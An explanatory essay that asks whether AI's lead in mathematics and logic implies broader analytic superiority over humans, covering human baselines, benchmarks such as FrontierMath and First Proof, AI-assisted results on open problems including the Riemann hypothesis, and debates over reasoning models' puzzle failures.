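# Does AI superiority in mathematics and logic imply broader analytic superiority over humans?

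## What does the question ask, and which humans is AI compared with?

Analysis, in the broad sense, means weighing evidence and reaching sound conclusions. Doctors do it when they diagnose, lawyers when they judge how a court will rule, and economists when they work out why prices rose. Mathematics and logic are the part of analysis where artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced furthest. AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. Some people expect this lead to spread to most intellectual work, while others expect it to stay uneven for a long time. Their disagreement is partly about machines and partly verbal, because people mean different things by "imply" and have different humans in mind.

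### The systems and the tasks

Most of the AI systems at issue are large language models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines such a model as one trained on large amounts of text to perform language tasks, such as generating, translating or summarising. Developers feed the model examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical weights when its output is wrong. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The report illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube", while a reasoning model tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the coffee bean. Developers strengthen this reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which the model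 tries answers and training shifts it towards those that earn a reward.

A benchmark is a standardised test, usually a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare systems. A proof checker is software that checks every step of a formally written proof. A widely used one is Lean, whose core is a small program that only checks proofs. According to Lean's manual, the software can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one its author intended. Someone who tries to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs such as 11 and 13) but makes a mistake in the definition may get a valid proof of a different statement.

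A structured reasoning task is one whose premises, permitted steps and standard of success are stated in full. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is an example. If you multiply the primes on any finite list together and add 1, dividing the result by any of them leaves a remainder of 1, so no prime on the list divides it. But every whole number above 1 has a prime divisor, so the list must be missing at least one prime. Following the proof requires the definitions and a few rules of arithmetic, but no facts about the world. Proving the theorem is also a verifiable task, meaning that someone can check the result quickly, cheaply and reliably.

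One English hospital trust's standardised mortality ratio rose from 99 to 118 in a year. The ratio is the number of deaths divided by the number expected from a statistical model for patients of that kind, times 100. It rises if more patients die, but also if the expected number falls, which can happen because staff recorded patients' illnesses differently. *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* describes how investigators separated the observed deaths from the expected ones and checked the data before examining the quality of care. The trust's own review of case notes found no significant concerns about care.

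At Stafford Hospital, by contrast, a mortality alert was critical in triggering an investigation that found severe failings in emergency care, according to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*. *The impact of changes in coding on mortality reports* found that changes in how English hospitals coded sepsis had altered expected death rates, which makes a hospital's figures hard to compare from year to year.

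So the same kind of signal can result from poor care or a change in record-keeping, and an analyst can't tell which from the number alone. The analyst has to know how coding works, what sort of patients the hospital admits and what changed on the wards. This is background knowledge, meaning facts and practical understanding that a problem depends on but doesn't include. The task is also open-ended. The analyst must decide what to look into and when to stop, and it takes an expert to judge whether the conclusion is sound.

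Many tasks fall between Euclid and the hospital. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has a five-level scale of problem solving that runs from structured problems in precise technical terms to unstructured, real-world ones that involve social complexity and draw on several fields. Kenneth Forbus and Patrick Kyllonen, who wrote the scale, attribute much of the remaining difficulty to noticing a problem in an everyday situation and putting it into a form that someone can work on, before any solving begins.

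Broad analytic superiority means doing better than people at weighing evidence and reaching sound conclusions across most fields, not only formal ones. Breadth can be a matter of degree. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a dispute on this point over artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches or surpasses people on almost all cognitive tasks. One well-known framework sorted systems into "narrow" and "general"; Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that generality is not a yes-or-no property and proposed five levels of it. A system could well be ahead of people in eight fields out of twenty, and whether it counts as "broadly superior" would then depend mostly on how the term is defined.

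### What "imply" can mean

Read strictly, "imply" means that no possible system could be superior in mathematics and logic without being superior in analysis generally. A single counterexample would disprove that claim. Douglas Hofstadter made a similar claim about chess in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, speculating that any program able to beat everyone would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored and would rather discuss poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, called this prediction thoroughly disproved after IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996. That was slightly premature, because Kasparov won that match 4–2. In May 1997 an upgraded Deep Blue, which evaluated some 200 million positions a second, won the rematch 3½–2½.

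The Computer History Museum describes Deep Blue as a specialised chess computer that won through large amounts of calculation. It could not discuss poetry, and according to Davis it could not even answer elementary questions about chess, such as what checkmate is or whether a bishop on a black square can ever reach a white one. Hofstadter said he used to think chess required thought and now realised it did not.

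Pocket calculators are a simpler example of the same point. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) observes that people routinely fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for machines. Yet a calculator couldn't lead a hospital inquiry.

Chess and long multiplication are only part of mathematics, but we can imagine a machine that finds a proof of every provable theorem without storing a single fact about hospitals. A formal proof is a finite string of symbols, so a fast enough computer could list all strings in order of length, run a proof checker on each, and stop at the first one that proves a given statement. Nobody can build this machine, because the number of strings grows exponentially with their length, but an entailment must hold for possible systems as well as actual ones.

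Superiority in mathematics and logic therefore doesn't guarantee broader analytic superiority, but few people who are impressed by AI mathematics claim that it does. Deep Blue is also an imperfect precedent for a language model. Its engineers built it for chess, with custom chips that generated chess moves, whereas a language model learns from text about medicine, law and history as well as mathematics.

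A weaker reading treats mathematical superiority as evidence, in the way that dark clouds imply rain. Broad superiority becomes more probable than it was before, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain system is broadly superior. They also think that a broadly superior system would excel at mathematics 95% of the time, and that a system without such breadth would do so 50% of the time. On learning that the system does excel, they should move to

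(0.20 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.50) ≈ 32%.

If they had put the 50% figure at 5%, the same news would have brought their estimate to about 83%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the answer depends mainly on how often excellence in mathematics occurs without breadth. Deep Blue and the calculator are examples of machines that excel at one formal skill and nothing else.

Among people, mathematical skill and broader analytic skill go together often enough that it is sensible to infer the second from the first. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, notes that we expect a strong reasoner to do well at both mathematical problems and complex legal cases, and that we associate reasoning with broad knowledge and a good memory. Psychological data support this: people's scores on different mental tests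 tend to rise and fall together, a pattern psychologists summarise as a "general factor". These data come from humans, but readers bring the same expectations to a language model when a benchmark has "reasoning" in its name. Freiesleben warns that reasoning may relate differently to a model's other abilities than it does to a person's. François Chollet is more sceptical. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his argument, benchmarks measure skill rather than intelligence, and enough training data can produce skill without any general capacity to reason. If Chollet is right, models that excel at mathematics but lack broader analytic ability should be common.

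Researchers can find out by comparing many systems on many tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the pattern to look for when checking what a test measures. A model that is above average on one mathematics benchmark should be above average on another, and mathematics scores should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on, say, geography trivia. If mathematics scores predict scores on all other tests equally well, that may indicate broad ability, or it may only show that some models are good at benchmarks. Many benchmarks are fairly structured, so a strong correlation among them could still leave the hospital case unresolved.

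The remaining reading is that the training that made AI superior in mathematics will also cause the wider ability. This differs from the evidential reading, since scores in mathematics and law might rise together even if practice at mathematics adds nothing to legal reasoning. The developers with the most computing power might just train harder on both. A training method might also be able to produce the wider ability before anybody has tried it outside mathematics, in which case current scores would show no link.

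People also treat two causal claims as one. The first is about transfer, a change in performance on one kind of task caused by training on another. To test it, researchers can take two copies of a model, train one further on mathematics and the other by the same amount on something else, and then give both the same problems in diagnosis or law. The second is that the method that worked in mathematics will work in other fields once developers apply it there. Testing this requires trying the method in the new field, because mathematics results cannot show whether it works there. Before they can try it, developers need a way to reward good answers in that field.

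### Which humans?

A human baseline consists of the people against whom researchers compare an AI's score, and the conditions those people worked under. Researchers at a single company have proposed quite different ones. The "Levels of AGI" framework, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, measures systems against skilled adults. In the version that *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces, a "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of such people, an "expert" system the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th. Above these sits "superhuman", which means outperforming everyone. (Deep Blue appears in the table as a narrow virtuoso, while calculator software does not count as AI at all.)

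*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, proposes comparing AI with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. These adults would do the same tasks as the AI, with the same instructions and tools, and the reported result would be the percentage of them that the AI outperforms.

Skilled people are far better at specialist work than a representative sample of adults. The median adult has never heard of a standardised mortality ratio, so an AI that investigates one better than the median adult has not achieved much. Using a high percentile instead doesn't fix this, because a representative sample of a thousand adults may well contain no research mathematician. Its 99th percentile in mathematics would then be somebody who was good at the subject in school. Burnell and colleagues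 acknowledge that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability, and that it is hard to quantify the uncertainty around a sample's top score. Comparing AI with the best living person requires deliberately searching for that person.

The comparison also depends on tools and colleagues. Burnell and colleagues would test an AI system together with its built-in tools, though they concede that this is like concluding that people become more intelligent when they get a calculator. If the AI has a search engine and a programming environment, a fair comparison gives them to the human too, and in real hospital inquiries the AI should usually be compared with a team. Time and money matter just as much. *The Relativity of AGI* argues that "human-level" comes with no agreed set of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities and no fixed budget of resources, and concludes that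 the phrase is useless for a theoretical definition. For practical purposes, it is enough to state the baseline each time.

Whether AI counts as superior can depend on which humans it is compared with. Suppose a test contains 50 past cases in which a hospital's death rate rose and a later inquiry established why. An AI system identifies the right cause in 31 of them, taking ten minutes and costing £2 per case.

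| Human baseline | Time per case | Correct out of 50 | The AI's 31 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median adult, with web search | 1 hour | 9 | higher |
| Typical hospital analyst | 10 minutes | 20 | higher |
| Typical hospital analyst | 1 day | 34 | lower |
| Best analyst in the country | 1 day | 41 | lower |
| Analyst, doctor and coding specialist, with full records | 1 week | 45 | lower |

"AI beats hospital analysts" and "hospital analysts beat AI" are both accurate reports of this test. Comparing AI and analysts at equal cost complicates the result further. One AI attempt costs £2, which buys four minutes of an analyst's time at £30 an hour, hardly enough to read the file. The £240 that an analyst costs for an eight-hour day would pay for 120 AI attempts. Those extra attempts help a lot if something can pick out the right answer among them. A proof checker can do that for a formal proof, but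 in the hospital case somebody would have to hold an inquiry to find out which answer was right.

Published comparisons often leave out the details a reader would need to place them in such a table. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images as well as text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argued that claims of superhuman performance in language understanding were not adequately grounded. It urged researchers to put as much effort into training, motivating and properly paying their human participants as goes into improving the systems. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, developers should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how long they had and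 how their test differed from the AI's.

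## Where does AI now outperform people in mathematics and logic?

AI can beat people at mathematics by scoring higher on a test that people have also taken or by solving a problem that nobody has solved. Solving an open problem is usually the greater feat, but it gives a less exact comparison with people. Everyone who takes a test faces the same questions, and failures lower the score. An AI that solves an open problem is being compared with the whole mathematical profession, which has had decades to try, but few mathematicians may ever have spent a month working on it seriously. The public also rarely hears about the other problems the AI failed to solve.

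### Tests that people have also taken

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest in which school students get nine hours over two days to solve six problems. In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six, which Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* treats as the tipping point for AI in mathematics. Their score of 35 out of 42 was exactly enough for a gold medal. About 11% of the contestants also won gold, so the models outscored almost nine in ten of the world's best school mathematicians, but a few contestants solved all six problems. Because Olympiad problems have known answers, the result didn't show whether AI could do research.

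FrontierMath is a harder test. Epoch AI, a research group, had mathematicians write several hundred new problems, each with an answer that a program can check. When the test came out in November 2024, the leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. A few months later, Epoch AI gave 23 of the problems to about forty people with strong mathematical backgrounds, who worked in eight teams with internet access for four and a half hours. *Is AI already superhuman on FrontierMath?* (2025) reports that the average team solved 19%, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%, and 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team. The model therefore did better than the average team but worse than the teams combined.

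Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that by October 2025 models had solved 57% of FrontierMath problems at least once. That figure pools every attempt by every model, and no single model would have scored as high in one sitting. The fair comparison is with the 35% that human teams solved collectively, although the two figures cover different selections of problems.

In September 2026 Epoch AI added FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 questions from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them, and an AI system must prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. Because the questions were open, the human score is zero by construction. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI had explained the trend toward such tests in May, saying that designers could no longer make a reasoning test that was text-only, quick to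 take and easy to grade, and on which human experts still outperformed AI.

### Problems that nobody had solved

The first research results were modest. In 2025 a team including the mathematicians Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs, on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert could have got any one of these results in a few months, whereas the team needed a day or two for each with AlphaEvolve. That autumn Ernest Ryu of UCLA used ChatGPT to settle a question about an optimisation method that had been open for 42 years. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs, and Ryu picked out the correct parts and fed them back.

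Famous problems began to fall in May 2026.

| Problem | Posed | AI result | Answer | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | May 2026 | False | Nine outside mathematicians read the proof |
| Jacobian conjecture, three or more variables | 1939 | By July 2026 | False | Direct calculation |
| Navier–Stokes problem | 1930s | September 2026 | Smooth flow can break down | Lean |
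| Local smoothing conjecture | 1991 | October 2026 | True | Lean |
| Existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory | Prize problem since 2000 | October 2026 | It exists | Computer proof, plus five experts on what it proved |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | November 2026 | True | Lean and several independent checkers |
| Invariant subspace problem | Mid-20th century | December 2026 | No | Company researchers and proof checkers |

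The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 pairs. A large square grid with unit spacing gives nearly 2*n*, since each inner point has four neighbours and each pair involves two points. If the grid is shrunk until five steps make one unit, each inner point has 12 partners, because 5 is also the diagonal of a 3-by-4 rectangle, and the total rises to nearly 6*n*. In bigger grids, some distances occur in even more ways, so the number of pairs can grow slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs stays below *n*<sup>1+δ</sup> once *n* is large enough.

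An OpenAI model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed δ, arrangements of arbitrarily many points exceed that bound. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* recounts that the company found the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model. Nine outside mathematicians verified it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, observed that the model had drawn on "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but thought that no human should get credit for the solution.

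The Jacobian conjecture illustrates how an answer can be hard to find and easy to check. It concerns polynomial maps, which move each point to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in the old ones. The map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*) is reversible, because sending (*u*, *v*) to (*u* − *v*², *v*) undoes it. The map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x*², *y*) is not reversible, because it sends both (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (1, 0).

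A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches area near each point. Write *P* and *Q* for the two new coordinates. The determinant is then

(∂*P*/∂*x*)(∂*Q*/∂*y*) − (∂*P*/∂*y*)(∂*Q*/∂*x*).

For the first map, the determinant is 1 × 1 − 2*y* × 0 = 1 everywhere. For the second, it is 2*x*, which varies with *x* and is zero when *x* = 0. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can always undo it. The conjecture covers any number of variables, with complex numbers as coordinates.

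A counterexample in three variables consists of three polynomials and two points. A computer can check it in seconds by working out the determinant, confirming that everything cancels except a constant, and confirming that the polynomials give the same values at both points.

Finding the polynomials is much harder. If all three have degree 5, each can have 56 terms, so there are 168 coefficients to choose. The determinant can have 455 terms, and all but the constant must vanish, so the coefficients have to satisfy 454 equations at once. Even if every coefficient had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would be 3<sup>168</sup> candidates. That is about 10<sup>80</sup>, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

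By July 2026, Anthropic's model Fable had helped to produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three variables. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that it was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. It also disproves the conjecture for every larger number of variables, since a map can leave the extra variables unchanged, but it does not settle the two-variable case.

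It would be natural to suspect that AI does well mainly on problems of this kind, where one lucky object ends the matter. OpenAI's mass release of 6 October 2026 is evidence against that. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 372 problems in it, of which only 78, or 21%, had counterexamples as their answers. Most of the results were general proofs. (Other writers count the release differently, with totals of up to 706 results.)

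The release is also unusual because the number of failures is known. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 open problems, so the success rate was around 9%, well below the 45% in an earlier announcement by the company. OpenAI listed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Four days after the release, 42% had complete Lean proofs, although nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at the frontier. They estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total cost per success was about eleven times that, which is still modest for research. There is no comparable human success rate, because no mathematician has tried 4,000 open problems.

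The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow must stay smooth or can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) answers that the flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations stop making sense, in finite time. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026), OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents (models that work through a task on their own). The agents took about 88 hours to reach a proof, and GPT‑6 Astra took another 17 to put it into Lean.

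People were closer to this result than those numbers suggest. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on the problem for almost a year with heavy use of AI tools. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) dates their breakthrough to 15 August. OpenAI launched its agents in September after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. Knowing that a problem has probably just been solved is an advantage, because it shows where effort is likely to succeed. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's. The agents outperformed every unaided mathematician, but it is less clear that they outperformed two mathematicians using AI.

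The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, holds that a wave can focus intensely at one place only briefly. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that OpenAI's model proved it in every dimension on 18 October 2026, with a new auxiliary equation as the key step, and that a Lean version followed the next day. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a region can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction. Wang and Joshua Zahl had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025. The comparison with humans is unusually direct because some of the best people in the field had been working on the same two problems and had got as far as two and three dimensions, respectively.

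It was difficult to establish what AI had proved about the Yang–Mills problem. The physics blog 4gravitons recounts in *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) that Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down their kind of theory in 1954. Physicists use it to describe the force that binds atomic nuclei. Its quantum version gives excellent predictions, but nobody had shown that it was mathematically well defined in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that the theory exists in this sense. The Millennium problem also asks for a proof of a "mass gap", meaning that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026) that this half was still open in late November.

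Five physicists and mathematicians reviewed the work and withheld OpenAI's proof materials during the review. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, report that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory, the same problem as in the twin-primes example. The committee had to devise stronger tests, which the submission then passed. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the construction rests. The AI built on decades of work by mathematical physicists and went further than they had, but human experts were still needed to judge whether it had succeeded.

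### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula predicts about 78,628. Bernhard Riemann connected the size of such errors to the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + … extended to complex values of *s*. In 1859 he conjectured that, apart from some trivial cases, the function equals zero only where the real part of *s* is ½, which is a line in the complex plane. If he was right, the count of primes stays as close to its predicted value as it possibly could, as Maier explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026). At a million, for instance, the error would have to be below 550. Mathematicians had used computers to check more than ten trillion zeros and found them all on the line, but there are infinitely many zeros, so such checks cannot prove the conjecture.

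On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Anthropic's Claude. Almost nobody had expected one so soon. Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050, and professional forecasters had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would fall by the end of the year, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Earlier successes had left open whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that this explanation fits the Riemann hypothesis poorly, because people had been naming it in advance as a test for decades.

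The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things that volunteers confirmed within a day:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people found independently.
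3. The theorem at the end of the code is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two separate tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

The last check guards against a bug in Lean itself. Two of the checkers come with a proof that they cannot accept a false proof, given the usual axioms of set theory. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran a further check on all 175,187 files and found that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of the proof about 220 times shorter, which also passed.

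Mathematicians accepted the proof before they understood it. Rubinstein has posted a 265-page guide, written with three AI systems, that reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright. An expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that Alpöge's own outline of the argument "reads like it was written by an insane person". The expert said that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

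In a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes choosing the approach, which consisted of two ideas that worked together in a simple setting and a guess about which setting would play the same role for the real problem. From there, Alpöge says, "Claude far outpaced me". For example, the argument had to repeat a construction in a long chain, and Claude suggested the length. Alpöge's timeline runs from an OpenAI result of 6 October to 16 November, so the last stretch took about six weeks.

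Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have produced the proof alone, and that an exceptional mathematician drove the whole process. Nobody has tested the first claim, but Alpöge's account supports the view that a human made the early choices. Torres notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Those results are therefore better evidence of what AI can do alone than the Riemann proof is, though the problems were less famous.

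It is strong evidence about how a mathematician using AI compares with mathematicians working without it. On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it, and Masullo says it is far from ready. Comparisons with unaided mathematicians are also getting harder. Quanta Magazine reports that about half of new mathematics papers now disclose some use of AI, and it thinks the real share is higher.

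On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, with Claude as its author, that settles the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator transforms vectors in a way that respects addition and scaling, as rotating or stretching them does. In a space with finitely many dimensions and complex coordinates, every operator leaves some line in place: it may stretch or turn vectors along that line, but they stay on it. This can fail in infinitely many dimensions. For example, the operator that shifts an infinite list of numbers one place to the right and puts a zero at the front keeps no line in place, but it does keep a larger set in place, the lists that start with zero.

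The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. Claude's paper constructs an operator that does not. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed proof checkers, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. Per Enflo and Charles Read had constructed such operators on other infinite-dimensional spaces in the twentieth century, but nobody had done so on a Hilbert space.

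### Logic

In some parts of logic, machines overtook people long before language models existed. The satisfiability problem gives you a formula such as

(*A* or *B*) and (not *A* or *B*) and (not *B* or *C*)

and asks whether some choice of true and false makes the whole formula true. Here it does: make *B* and *C* true. With 100 variables there are about 10<sup>30</sup> choices, but ordinary programs called SAT solvers can rule out huge numbers of them at once. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used one to show that you can colour the whole numbers up to 7,824 red and blue so that no *a*² + *b*² = *c*² has all three numbers in one colour, but that you can't do it up to 7,825. The proof took up 200 terabytes. No person could have produced it.

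AI can now also prove theorems about satisfiability, which is a different skill. Formulas with two variables in each bracket, like the one above, are easy to settle, but they become difficult with three. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that any method for the three-variable version must take at least 2<sup>δ*n*</sup> steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables and δ is some fixed number above zero. Researchers widely believed this conjecture, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and hundreds of papers assumed it to argue that other problems were hard.

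In October 2026 an OpenAI system proved it false. However small a δ you pick, some method is faster than 2<sup>δ*n*</sup> once *n* is large. The proof has a Lean version, and OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* suggests treating it and the other October results as raw research data for experts to interpret. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the proof does not show that P = NP (roughly, that every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve) and provides no practical shortcut. The human baseline is three decades of work by complexity theorists, most of whom expected the opposite answer.

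Formal deduction means deriving a conclusion by explicit rules with no gaps. Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem leaves a lot for expert readers to fill in. In 2026, Claude turned it into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days with limited human guidance, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*. Specialists had expected the job to take years. Claude therefore beat human formalisers on speed by a very wide margin, though it did not discover the theorem.

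Language models had more trouble with logic grid puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house, who owns which pet and so on. A puzzle with five houses and five attributes has about 25 billion possible arrangements. Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 logic grid puzzles in *ZebraLogic*. OpenAI's o1 solved about 80% of them, but accuracy fell steeply as the puzzles grew.

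In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple attached much more importance to a similar drop. They used four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Another was a river crossing with a small boat and rules about who could be left with whom. A simulator checked every move. The researchers compared reasoning models with versions of the same models that answered without long reasoning.

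On small puzzles, the ordinary versions of the models did as well as the reasoning versions or better. The reasoning versions did better on medium puzzles, but neither could solve the large ones. As the puzzles neared the size at which the reasoning models failed completely, those models began to write less, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve such problems.

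The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Alex Lawsen wrote with Claude Opus. Lawsen later said that it had begun as a joke and contained mistakes. Its objection to the river-crossing puzzle is decisive. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, so the Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving impossible problems. Another objection was that models ran out of space to list the moves in Hanoi, which takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves with *n* discs, or 32,767 for 15 discs. But models were already failing at ten discs, which take only 1,023 moves, a list that would have fitted easily. Lawsen also asked models for a program that prints the moves, and they wrote correct ones.

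Together, the experiments suggest that the models had a correct method for solving Hanoi but could not carry out a long solution without a mistake. Even a small error rate is enough to cause this, since a solver that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will finish ten discs about 36% of the time and 15 discs almost never. This does not explain every failure, because some models went wrong within a few moves on solvable river-crossing puzzles. But it fits a November 2025 result from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, in which Elliot Meyerson and colleagues split Hanoi with 20 discs into single moves and had several copies of a small model vote on each. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

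A current model working as an agent can solve the puzzle more easily by writing and running a dozen lines of code. Whether that counts as reasoning is debatable, but a sensible person would do the same. The Apple team tested no people, so its results do not show whether the models were worse than humans at these puzzles. Most people working through the ten-disc puzzle by hand would lose their place well before the final move, number 1,023.

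## Is AI ahead in every part of a mathematician's work?

Besides proving theorems, mathematicians choose which problems to work on, form the concepts that make them tractable, explain their proofs, and work out how each result relates to existing knowledge. These tasks draw on the same literature as proving does, and language models have trained on it. If surpassing humans in one kind of reasoning automatically leads AI to surpass them in others, it should do so in these related tasks long before it does in hospital inquiries.

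### Finding proofs under test conditions

Company announcements are a poor guide to how often AI finds a proof because, as Terence Tao said in a lecture, "successes are announced and failures are not." Adamczewski and Bloom quote him in *FrontierMath Erdős*, for which they gave five AI systems 68 open Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four solved none.

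First Proof, a project run by four mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems that contributors have already solved in their own research. The contributors keep their proofs private until the systems have tried the problems, so a model can't have seen the solutions in training. Nature described the June 2026 round as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

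In an informal first round in February, the organisers published ten problems and gave anyone a week to try them. Johnson (2026) reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the four organisers, estimated that AI solved roughly six to eight. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had sometimes suggested which strategies to retry and had picked the best of several attempts for some problems, so the February figure doesn't show what AI could do alone.

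For the next two rounds, the organisers ran every system themselves, with a limit of 24 hours and no human help. About thirty experts then graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the human proofs | Up to 8 pages | Up to 12 pages |
| AI systems tested | 4 | 5 |
| Problems solved by at least one system | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
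| ProofCouncil | 7 solved for $3,200 | 9 solved for $1,888 |
| OpenAI's model alone | 5 solved for $117 | 7 solved for $36 |

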